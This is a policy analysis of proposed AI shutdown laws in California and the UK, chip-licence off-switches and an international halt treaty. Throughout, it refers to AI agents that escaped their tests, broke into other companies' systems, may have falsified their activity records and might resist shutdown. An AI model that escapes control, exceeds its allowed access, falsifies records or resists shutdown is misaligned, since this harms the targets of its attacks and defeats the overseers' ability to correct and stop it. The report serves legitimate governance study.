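SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Before training one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", in the words of the digest on LegiPlex. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any altered copies, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer had to set out in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the law, but no agency could order a shutdown.

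A company that runs its model only on machines it owns or rents would have found it hardest to keep a complete list of the model's copies, as OpenAI's slow shutdown in July 2026 showed.

The clause worried developers of open-weight models more, because they can't stop a copy that someone else has downloaded. Suppose a company publishes a $200 million model and a hobbyist spends $5,000 adapting it on her own computer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it so that the company would not need to be able to stop her copy. But the company would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause a catastrophe, so it might have decided not to publish the weights.

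Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might switch off. The amendment mostly resolves this concern for programmers who run their own copies. Those who use a model through its developer's servers already depend on the developer to keep it running. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the shutdown clause among the provisions that drew the main criticisms of the bill, along with new liability for harm and identity checks on cloud customers.

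Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill's duties were light for companies that could spend $100 million on a model. That seems right for the amended shutdown clause, but the amendment made the clause workable by exempting the copies that would be hardest to stop.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown clause. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He did not rule out a state law, but wanted it to rest on evidence. The experts he then convened called for rules "commensurate with the associated risk", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible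 Harms,' Experts Say*.

Newsom signed their main recommendations into law on September 29, 2025, as *California SB 53* (2025). The law also singles out large models but requires much less of their developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Lawmakers dropped a plan to require independent audits, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

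*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better laws later.

The law's definition of an incident limits that evidence. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer can count only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require a report.

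### What Newsom asked for in September 2026

In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang (2026) attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their tests and attacked other companies. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had backed the Anthropic chief executive's call to slow development.

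*Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. It had to consult Cal OES and national experts on at least four ideas:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' labs for periodic audits and evaluations
- having such verifiers check the safety documents that companies file
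- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with verifiers testing it on an ongoing basis
- counting more kinds of loss of control as reportable incidents, including those of the summer

Five days later, Newsom named four advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI. Rob Reich of Stanford University advised the US AI Safety Institute.

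The order sped up the implementation of SB 813, an earlier law under which California will certify independent verifiers, but it could not create a kill switch by itself. The agency must publish the application procedure by May 1, 2027, so a certified verifier probably won't test a kill switch before the middle of that year.

A good test would look for copies that the company has forgotten. A verifier could start 20 harmless agents in different parts of a company's network without telling the staff who run the switch, order a stop, and see which agents are still running. Stopping all 20 would be weak evidence, because a switch that misses 14% of agents has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.86²⁰). The verifier would have to repeat the test with many more agents.

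### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and letting the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report envisions several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

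| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers be able to shut a model down? | Yes, before training it | No | Yes, and they must demonstrate it |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The developer | The developer | The developer or, in an emergency, the state |
| Compulsory outside checks | Yearly audits | None | Independent verifiers during training, development and use |
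| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The shorter deadline would make reports useful during an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22, a week before the company found the last version still running. If the agents' behaviour on June 27 had counted as an incident, the report would have been due twelve days before the break-in.

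The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That condition limits state interference, but it would have made the power useless in July, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking anyone and hadn't refused to stop them. The demonstrations and faster reports would probably have helped more than the power to give orders.

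An official deciding whether to order a shutdown needs to know that the danger is real and that the company isn't dealing with it. California's plan has an advantage over the federal bill here, because verifiers inside the company could provide evidence on both points. They would need their own access to the agents' activity, though, because the agents might have falsified the records. Periodic audits would also be too slow for an attack that lasts four days.

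The verifiers may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The November report therefore recommends that the state license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. State assignment would remove that pressure but could create pressure to agree with state officials, since verifiers would depend on the state for work.

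The recommendations would also cover more companies than a revenue test does. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, the auditing nonprofit AVERI welcomes the idea that the law should cover any company that spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. The law would then apply to a start-up that has a dangerous model but few customers. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI writes that he expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice in it on how emergency powers should work.

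### Blocking a release and stopping a running system

On December 7, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act* (2026), which would put much of this into law. The bill would let Cal OES order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

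An order blocking a release keeps a finished model from the public. Like the federal proposals to require approval before release, it avoids suddenly shutting down a model people already use, though a mistaken order loses the company sales and delays a better model for customers. It does not affect models used only inside the company, such as the one behind most of the July attack, but it may be the only effective way to halt an open-weight model.

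An order to suspend use stops a system that is already running, so it can end an attack but can also disrupt everyone who depends on the model. If the order covered only customers' access, the company's own agents would keep running. The law would have to specify whether "use" includes a developer's tests, or it would have the same problem with testing as the federal bill.

Suspending training is the easiest option to undo. The company can save its progress and resume later, although its rented chips may sit idle. A suspension would have stopped the agents that left one another messages in May, but not those taking the cybersecurity test in July.

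### Acting before a court hears the company

An emergency order would take effect before a judge had heard the company's side. The company could lose millions of dollars a day because of an official's mistake and would probably never recover the money.

The US Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before a hearing in an emergency if one follows promptly. In 1981 it upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine that posed an imminent danger. California's Administrative Procedure Act similarly requires state agencies that use its emergency procedure to give their reasons, hear the other side beforehand if practicable, and begin a fuller proceeding within ten days. The other side can also go to court.

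Slow courts strengthen the case for shutting down an agent before a hearing only if the danger is growing. Suppose an agent would do $50 million of damage a day, a mistaken shutdown would cost $20 million a day, and a hearing would take three days. By the earlier rule for halts, the state should act before the hearing if the probability of real danger is above 60 / (60 + 150), or about 29%. This threshold would be the same if the hearing took six days, because both costs would double. But if the damage doubled every day, the threshold would be about 15% with a three-day hearing and 4% with a six-day one.

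The same reasoning favours a hearing before most orders blocking a release. An unreleased model that stays on secure machines does little damage while a judge considers the case. If developers had to give the state 30 days' notice of a release, a court could often rule before anyone lost anything.

Recent cases about other emergency powers show how much the speed of court review can vary. In May 2025 the US Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open days before it was due to close. The plant's owner had spent years getting approval for the closure, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). These orders last at most 90 days, but the department kept renewing them. The court struck down the order in September 2026, more than 15 months after the department issued it. Law360's *DC Circ. Nixes Energy Dept.'s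 Order To Keep Coal Plant Open* reports that the judges considered it an unjustified expansion of the department's emergency authority.

Courts can act much faster when someone asks them to suspend an order temporarily. On November 13, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency gave the Army an emergency permit to blow up 68 drums of unstable explosive in Iowa. Environmental groups sued, and the Eighth Circuit put the permit on hold. Ten days after the agency issued the permit, the court let it stand (*Iowa Environmental Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

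A shutdown law could apply both lessons by giving a court a few days to decide whether an order stays in force, and by making the order expire unless the state presents new evidence for renewing it.

### Political misuse and free speech

A governor could use shutdown orders against a company that had criticised him or backed his opponent. The governor appoints the director of Cal OES, and many expect Newsom, whose plan this is, to run for president. He leaves office in January, but his successors would have the same power.

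Courts can protect companies from some of this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a state regulator may not use her power over companies to punish or suppress views she dislikes. But a company has to prove the motive, which is hard if there is also a real safety problem. A private threat of an order could also be enough to win concessions, and would leave the company with nothing to appeal. The law could make misuse harder by requiring a verifier's written finding before an order and published reasons afterwards.

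Politics can also cause a missed trigger. California collects a lot of tax from its AI companies and their employees, so a governor might hesitate to shut down the largest of them.

Companies could also argue that an order violates their right to free speech because a model's answers, or its published weights, are speech. US courts rarely let officials forbid speech in advance, but the law is unsettled on whether answers and weights count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

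The argument is strongest against an order that blocks the publication of weights or responds to a model's political output. It is weak against an order to stop agents breaking into computers, because the state would be stopping a break-in regardless of what text the agents produced. A shutdown law would be easier to defend if its triggers described harmful actions, such as unauthorised access, rather than harmful content.

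### One state and a national service

If Cal OES shut down a model used nationwide, officials whom nobody in Ohio elected could cut off an Ohio hospital's access to it. An order that applied only to Californian users would mostly avoid this objection, but it would be nearly useless against an escaped agent, which can run in a data centre in another state and attack computers anywhere.

Under the US Constitution, states may not regulate business that takes place wholly elsewhere. They have more freedom to regulate sales within the state, even when this affects producers outside it. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That decision only partly supports California's plan, because the pork law covered only sales within California, while a shutdown order would also affect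 sales in other states.

California's best reply is that it would be regulating companies on its own territory. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. Officials could order the people who control the models to shut them down, even if the chips are elsewhere. But the state would have little power over a company based outside California, and none over an agent running on a stranger's computer in another country.

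The federal government may try to stop California. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, which Bauer-Kahan called an attack on "states' constitutional authority", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, but Congress can override state laws. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It could prevent California from suspending a model's training but leave the state more room to issue orders about the model's use.

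Supporters of the state plan reply that Congress hasn't passed such a law. A federal power would suit a national service better, and California could write its law to give way to an equally strong federal one.

### What the Legislature would have to pass

The November recommendations have no legal force. Cal OES will get a shutdown power only if both houses pass AB 1 or a similar bill and the new governor, Xavier Becerra, signs it. Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

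Besides naming Cal OES, the law needs to set a standard of evidence, a time limit for each order and a rule for restarting the model, and to provide quick access to the courts. Cal OES has mostly dealt with natural disasters, so it would also need staff who can judge a company's claim that it has an incident under control.

A companion bill, SB 27, would give Cal OES powers closer to throttling. The agency could limit the computing power a company devotes to developing advanced AI, or delay the company's internal use of models that automate AI research. The bill aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Cal OES could impose these limits well before an emergency, when a mistake would do less harm.

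Neither bill regulates the permissions an owner gives an agent. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, argues in CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026) that safety rules should also cover the authority people delegate to AI systems. An agent with fewer permissions would do less damage in the hours before Cal OES could act.

AVERI wanted Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature instead of waiting. A normal bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

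## Britain's refusal of a national shutdown power

On September 11, 2026, the British government rejected a proposal to let a minister shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Most of the advanced models people use in Britain belong to American or Chinese companies. California, by contrast, could give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic because both have their headquarters there.

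### The last-resort clause

The proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect the computer systems behind services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the first version, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), in the House of Commons, with eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and the independents. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons passed the bill on June 16 without the amendment. In August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, tabled a revised version in the House of Lords, and it attracted wide attention in September.

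The peers' text is in a list of amendments published by UK Parliament. It would have allowed a Secretary of State, a senior minister, to order a shutdown if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that:

- a computer system covered by the bill had been compromised
- an AI system that was running in a data centre or widely available in Britain had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

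This trigger could have applied earlier than the US bill's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The British bill counts any unauthorised access as a compromise, so a minister could have acted when an agent entered an electricity company's network, before it cut off anyone's power. The clause also covered people who misuse an AI system, whereas the US bill mostly covers systems that misbehave. But a model that had escaped its developer's control without yet affecting an essential service would not have met the trigger.

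The power would have let the minister shut down a whole data centre or a widely available AI system. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and practise shutdowns regularly. Before restarting, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The US bill has no such restart rule and doesn't require companies to practise.

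The minister would have had to explain each order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. Operators who ignored the rules on equipment and drills could have faced up to two years in prison, and the minister could have sent someone to close their premises or turn off their systems. Those operators could then have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. Compensation would have reduced the harm to a company from a shutdown triggered by mistake, but the clause set no time limit on shutdowns.

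The clause provided only that ministers "may" give themselves the power through later regulations, so passing it would not have created a working shutdown mechanism. A government that opposed the power could have accepted the clause and never used it.

### The government's argument and the supporters' case

The government refused a national shutdown power mainly because blocking a model inside Britain does little if the model runs abroad or its developer keeps working on it there. A quotation in the headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) expresses the same concern about systems built in the United States.

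Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said he understood the decision. He considers a switch in one country unworkable unless AI providers and the wider infrastructure are part of it, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor.

The peers had partly met that objection. Sobel's version put duties only on data-centre operators, but theirs also covered companies that make AI systems widely available in Britain, wherever the systems run. This would have had some effect on a company with staff or property in the country. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London although its parent company is American. The threat of a British prison sentence would have much less effect on a company with nobody in Britain.

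Clement-Jones had called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He stressed that it would be a last resort and that the person using it would be democratically accountable, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. His argument requires only that a British minister be able to shut down some dangerous systems, not all AI, and a minister could shut down any system running on British servers.

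### Three places the danger could come from

Suppose an AI agent is disrupting a British electricity company and will do £1 billion of damage if nobody stops it. The effect a shutdown order can have depends on where the model runs and how the agent reaches the company. The costs in the table below are invented, and the last column applies the earlier rule for when a halt is worth its cost.

| Where the model runs | What the minister orders | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of damage prevented | Worthwhile if the danger's probability is above |
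|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Britain | The provider stops the model | £5 million | 90% | 0.6% |
| In Britain | The data centre closes | £50 million | 90% | 5% |
| In Britain, with a backup abroad | The data centre closes | £50 million | 10% | 33% |
| Abroad, and the company uses it over the internet | The provider cuts off all British customers | £100 million | 90% | 10% |
| Abroad, and it is attacking the company | The provider cuts off all British customers | £100 million | None | Never |

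If the model runs on British servers, an order could stop the agent directly. The provider could stop the model and leave everyone else in the building online. Closing the data centre doesn't need the provider's help, but it would also cut off unrelated customers, perhaps including a hospital, and it might not stop the agent. Axios points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the most powerful systems run across many computers. Large online services often send requests to another site automatically when one fails, so closing a data centre near London could move the model's work to Ireland. The minister would therefore usually do better to order the provider to stop the model, and to close the building only if the provider could not or would not comply.

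If the electricity company itself runs the agent on an American model over the internet, cutting off British access would work fairly well, though any program the agent had already started could keep running. The model would also remain available abroad, and someone in Britain could reach it by routing a connection through another country.

Every British business using the model would lose access to it, even though only one company's agent was dangerous. The disruption could also spread beyond Britain. When the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality in June, the company withdrew them from everyone. Customers are easier to sort by country than by nationality, but a provider in a hurry might still turn off more than the minister had asked for.

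An escaped AI agent on a foreign server could attack a British company without using a British customer's account. Cutting off British customers' access to AI services would not stop the agent, and could take away AI tools that the company's defenders were using. Closing British data centres would help only if the agent was using computers inside them, for instance to hide where the attack came from.

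The electricity company could still protect itself by cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting the machines under attack. But as in the Hugging Face attack, only the company running the agent could stop it at the source. Britain would need help from that company or its government, perhaps under an international agreement.

The government's objection is therefore decisive when an attack comes from abroad but weak when the model runs on British servers. The power's value depends partly on how common each case is. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI emergency that would cost Britain £10 billion, and that a shutdown order prevents half of the damage whenever it can reach the system. If orders could reach 40% of such systems, the power would prevent an average of £20 million of damage a year. If they could reach only 10%, it would prevent £5 million. The equipment and drills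 could easily cost more than that, and the calculation leaves out the risk that a minister or an attacker misuses the switch.

### Ordering British users to disconnect

While the government opposed a shutdown switch for AI systems, it was seeking another power that could have a similar effect on a single organisation. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated September 4, includes a government proposal that would let the Secretary of State order an organisation that provides or supports an essential service to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to disable them, if those goods or services created a risk to national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

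The text doesn't mention AI, but "services" seems broad enough to include a language model. If so, a minister could order the electricity company to disconnect its agent from the American model while every other British customer kept using it. The order would go to a company in Britain, so the developer would not need to cooperate. The minister would also need less evidence of harm than under the last-resort clause, because a risk that "could arise" would be enough, as long as the order was necessary and proportionate.

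This power is less suited to an emergency already under way. It would apply only to organisations that earlier regulations had named or described. The minister would have to allow a reasonable time to comply, and would have to consult the company and the supplier unless consultation was impracticable or would harm national security. Like the last-resort clause, the power could do nothing about an agent attacking from abroad.

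Clement-Jones also proposed an amendment that would have let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards and require companies to suspend systems that failed them. A further amendment, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would have barred certain AI services from use in Britain until their providers proved to the institute that the services could not evade shutdown. That is very hard to prove, because even hundreds of successful tests can miss rare behaviour.

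### The October clause

On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. His statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), focused largely on preparation. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments. Unlike a national off switch, such repairs help against attacks from anywhere. Narayan also said ministers were considering how the bill could help people identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents.

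The government tabled its clause on AI companies a week later, on October 19. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that don't comply. A developer could fall under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model, and this could apply even if the model was open-weight and someone else had adapted it.

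Smith's summary does not list an order to suspend a system among the powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* doesn't mention one either, and describes the purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. It is still unclear whether ministers could ever use the clause to halt a model. "Sanctions" could mean a fine or a ban on supplying British customers, and the government plans to set out further rules in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Even a ban would punish a company for refusing to cooperate, which is different from stopping a dangerous system as quickly as possible.

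| Proposal | Who would receive the order | Could it halt an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-resort clause, which the government rejected | Data centres and AI providers | Yes, in an emergency |
| Clement-Jones's powers for the AI Security Institute | Companies that provide or operate advanced AI | Yes, if the system failed safety standards |
| The government's power over suppliers | Organisations behind essential services | It could stop their use of the system, but not the system itself |
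| The government's October clause | AI companies, including foreign ones | No such order in Smith's or Telecompaper's summary |

Rejecting a shutdown power because models run abroad is consistent with seeking powers over foreign developers. An inspection can take place months before any emergency. A company that wants to keep its British customers has a reason to agree to one, but the threat of losing those customers would not stop an agent that has escaped.

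Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers late in the bill's passage, leaving Parliament probably only one day to examine them. She also worries that developers will release their models later in Britain, or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. British companies need the newest models partly to find their own security flaws before attackers do, so delays could make these companies less safe.

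The bill was nearly through Parliament by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later. It becomes law only when both houses agree on the same text and the King gives his assent.

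## Chip controls and an internationally agreed halt

An order to a developer can't stop copies of its model that other people have downloaded or stolen. But every copy needs chips to run, so some researchers propose controlling the chips instead, along with an international agreement on when to halt AI.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

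The real gap may be wider, because developers can train their models on the questions in public tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

If a government made a company withdraw a model that is dangerously good at breaking into computers, these estimates suggest that people could download an equally capable one three to ten months later. Software companies would have that time to repair their products. A ban on new open-weight releases would extend the halt, but it would not affect copies that people already have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

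### Chips that run only with a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes building a security module into each AI chip in a data centre. The module would check for up-to-date software and a valid "operating licence" from the manufacturer or a regulator, and would block the chip unless it had both.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes in detail how such a licence could work:

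1. A circuit on the chip generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signed number is the licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature, using a public key built into the chip, and adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

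The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the circuit generates a new number each time. The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip has to ask for a new licence.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, with each circuit controlling a small but essential function. An attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

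The licence has to expire automatically because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The authority halts the chip by not renewing its licence. This also works against an agent that would resist a shutdown, unless the agent can steal the key or persuade the authority to renew the licence.

However, waiting for a licence to lapse is slow. If each licence covers a week's work, a chip can keep running for up to a week after the authority decides to stop it. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the 8th and Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th, so week-long licences issued on the 7th would have outlasted the attack. Daily licences would allow a faster halt, but a two-day network failure would stop every chip that relied on them. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-delivered storage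 devices as a backup.

### What exists and what needs hardening

Many devices already have parts of this system. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check the chips in its data centres remotely for tampering. Nvidia's training chips contain secure cryptographic modules, according to Fist (2024). In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated that the security module in an Intel processor could help prevent unauthorised use of an AI model.

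But companies generally don't design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS suggests starting with software updates for exported chips, then making chips that show visible signs of tampering, and finally chips that resist it. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years. The system would also need inspections and a register of who owns each chip.

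Older chips would remain a problem because they would lack the new hardware. If the world had 10 million AI chips when the rule took effect and 100 million a few years later, the older chips would make up only 10% of the total, but they could still train a dangerous model. Software updates could add a weaker form of licensing to some of them, if their owners installed the updates.

### Objections to switches in chips

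Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes built-in chip controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that Nvidia chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It gives the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced people's trust in the technology.

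CNAS (2024) had already argued that such mechanisms can be good or bad depending on their design. It cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example, because it allows only legitimate system software to run on a device, which makes the device less attractive to thieves. CNAS also wants licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips. This would leave out the chips in hospital scanners, but not those in data centres that hospitals rely on.

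Nvidia's case is strongest against secret controls, and a licence would not be secret. But its warning about a single point of failure also applies to licences. Someone who stole the authority's key could disable the off switch by issuing unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would eventually stop all the chips.

Petrie proposes keeping backups, using different keys for different batches of chips and dividing the power to sign among several organisations. If a licence needs signatures from any three of five organisations, a forger has to steal three keys, and an attacker who wants to stop the chips has to destroy three. If all five must sign, a forger needs five keys, but losing one key and its backups blocks all licences. When *k* of *n* organisations must sign, forging a licence takes *k* keys and blocking all licences takes *n* − *k* + 1. The same rule applies if the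 signers are governments, so if both the United States and China had to sign, either could stop the other's chips by refusing.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is closer to requiring location tracking than to requiring licences. In November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating over the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether someone has smuggled them to a prohibited destination.

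The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even these mechanisms could give attackers new openings. It adds that the bill would have officials study additional mechanisms, including a kill switch. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters reply that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause they quote only says that the bill does not require one.

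The US chip industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) points out that the bill makes inspections optional and calls them "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips elsewhere, so she recommends random inspections like those at nuclear sites.

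### Stopping training and stopping running systems

A halt can apply to training new models, to running existing ones (inference), or to both. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, treat restricting each as a separate capacity. They add a third, restricting post-training, which is further training of an existing model. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, and governments have to restrict inference.

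The table shows what some of their measures could stop. Its last column gives the researchers' ratings of how ready the technology is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototypes exist.

| Measure | Does it stop training? | Does it stop running systems? | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computing power used to train a model | Yes, above the limit | No | High |
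| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Largely, on those chips | No | Medium |
| Closing chip factories | No, but it limits future training | No | High |
| Controls at data centres, such as switching off chips | Yes | Yes, at those sites | High |
| Controls built into chips, such as licences | Yes | Yes, on those chips | Low |
| Limits on publishing weights | No | No, but they prevent new copies | High |
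| Models that nobody can retrain | Only post-training | No | Low |

The low rating for controls built into chips is more pessimistic than CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years. They may differ partly over what counts as a prototype, since existing chips have many of the parts but not a complete system that can withstand a determined attacker.

Rival countries could verify from outside that chip factories had closed, for example with satellite images or by monitoring electricity use. But closing the factories would leave every existing chip running, so it would help only if governments acted before there was enough hardware to build a dangerous system.

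For an emergency, the researchers suggest tracing an escaped system through its internet addresses and requiring cloud providers and banks to check that their customers are people. Shutting down a system is fairly simple if it is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, the options include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers don't know whether even these would work.

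### A draft agreement between governments

In November 2025, a MIRI team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition it proposes, and the halt could last for decades.

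The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations with decimal numbers.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models from before the agreement | Banned |

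The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned it. People could keep using existing models, so the agreement would halt training but not shut down agents.

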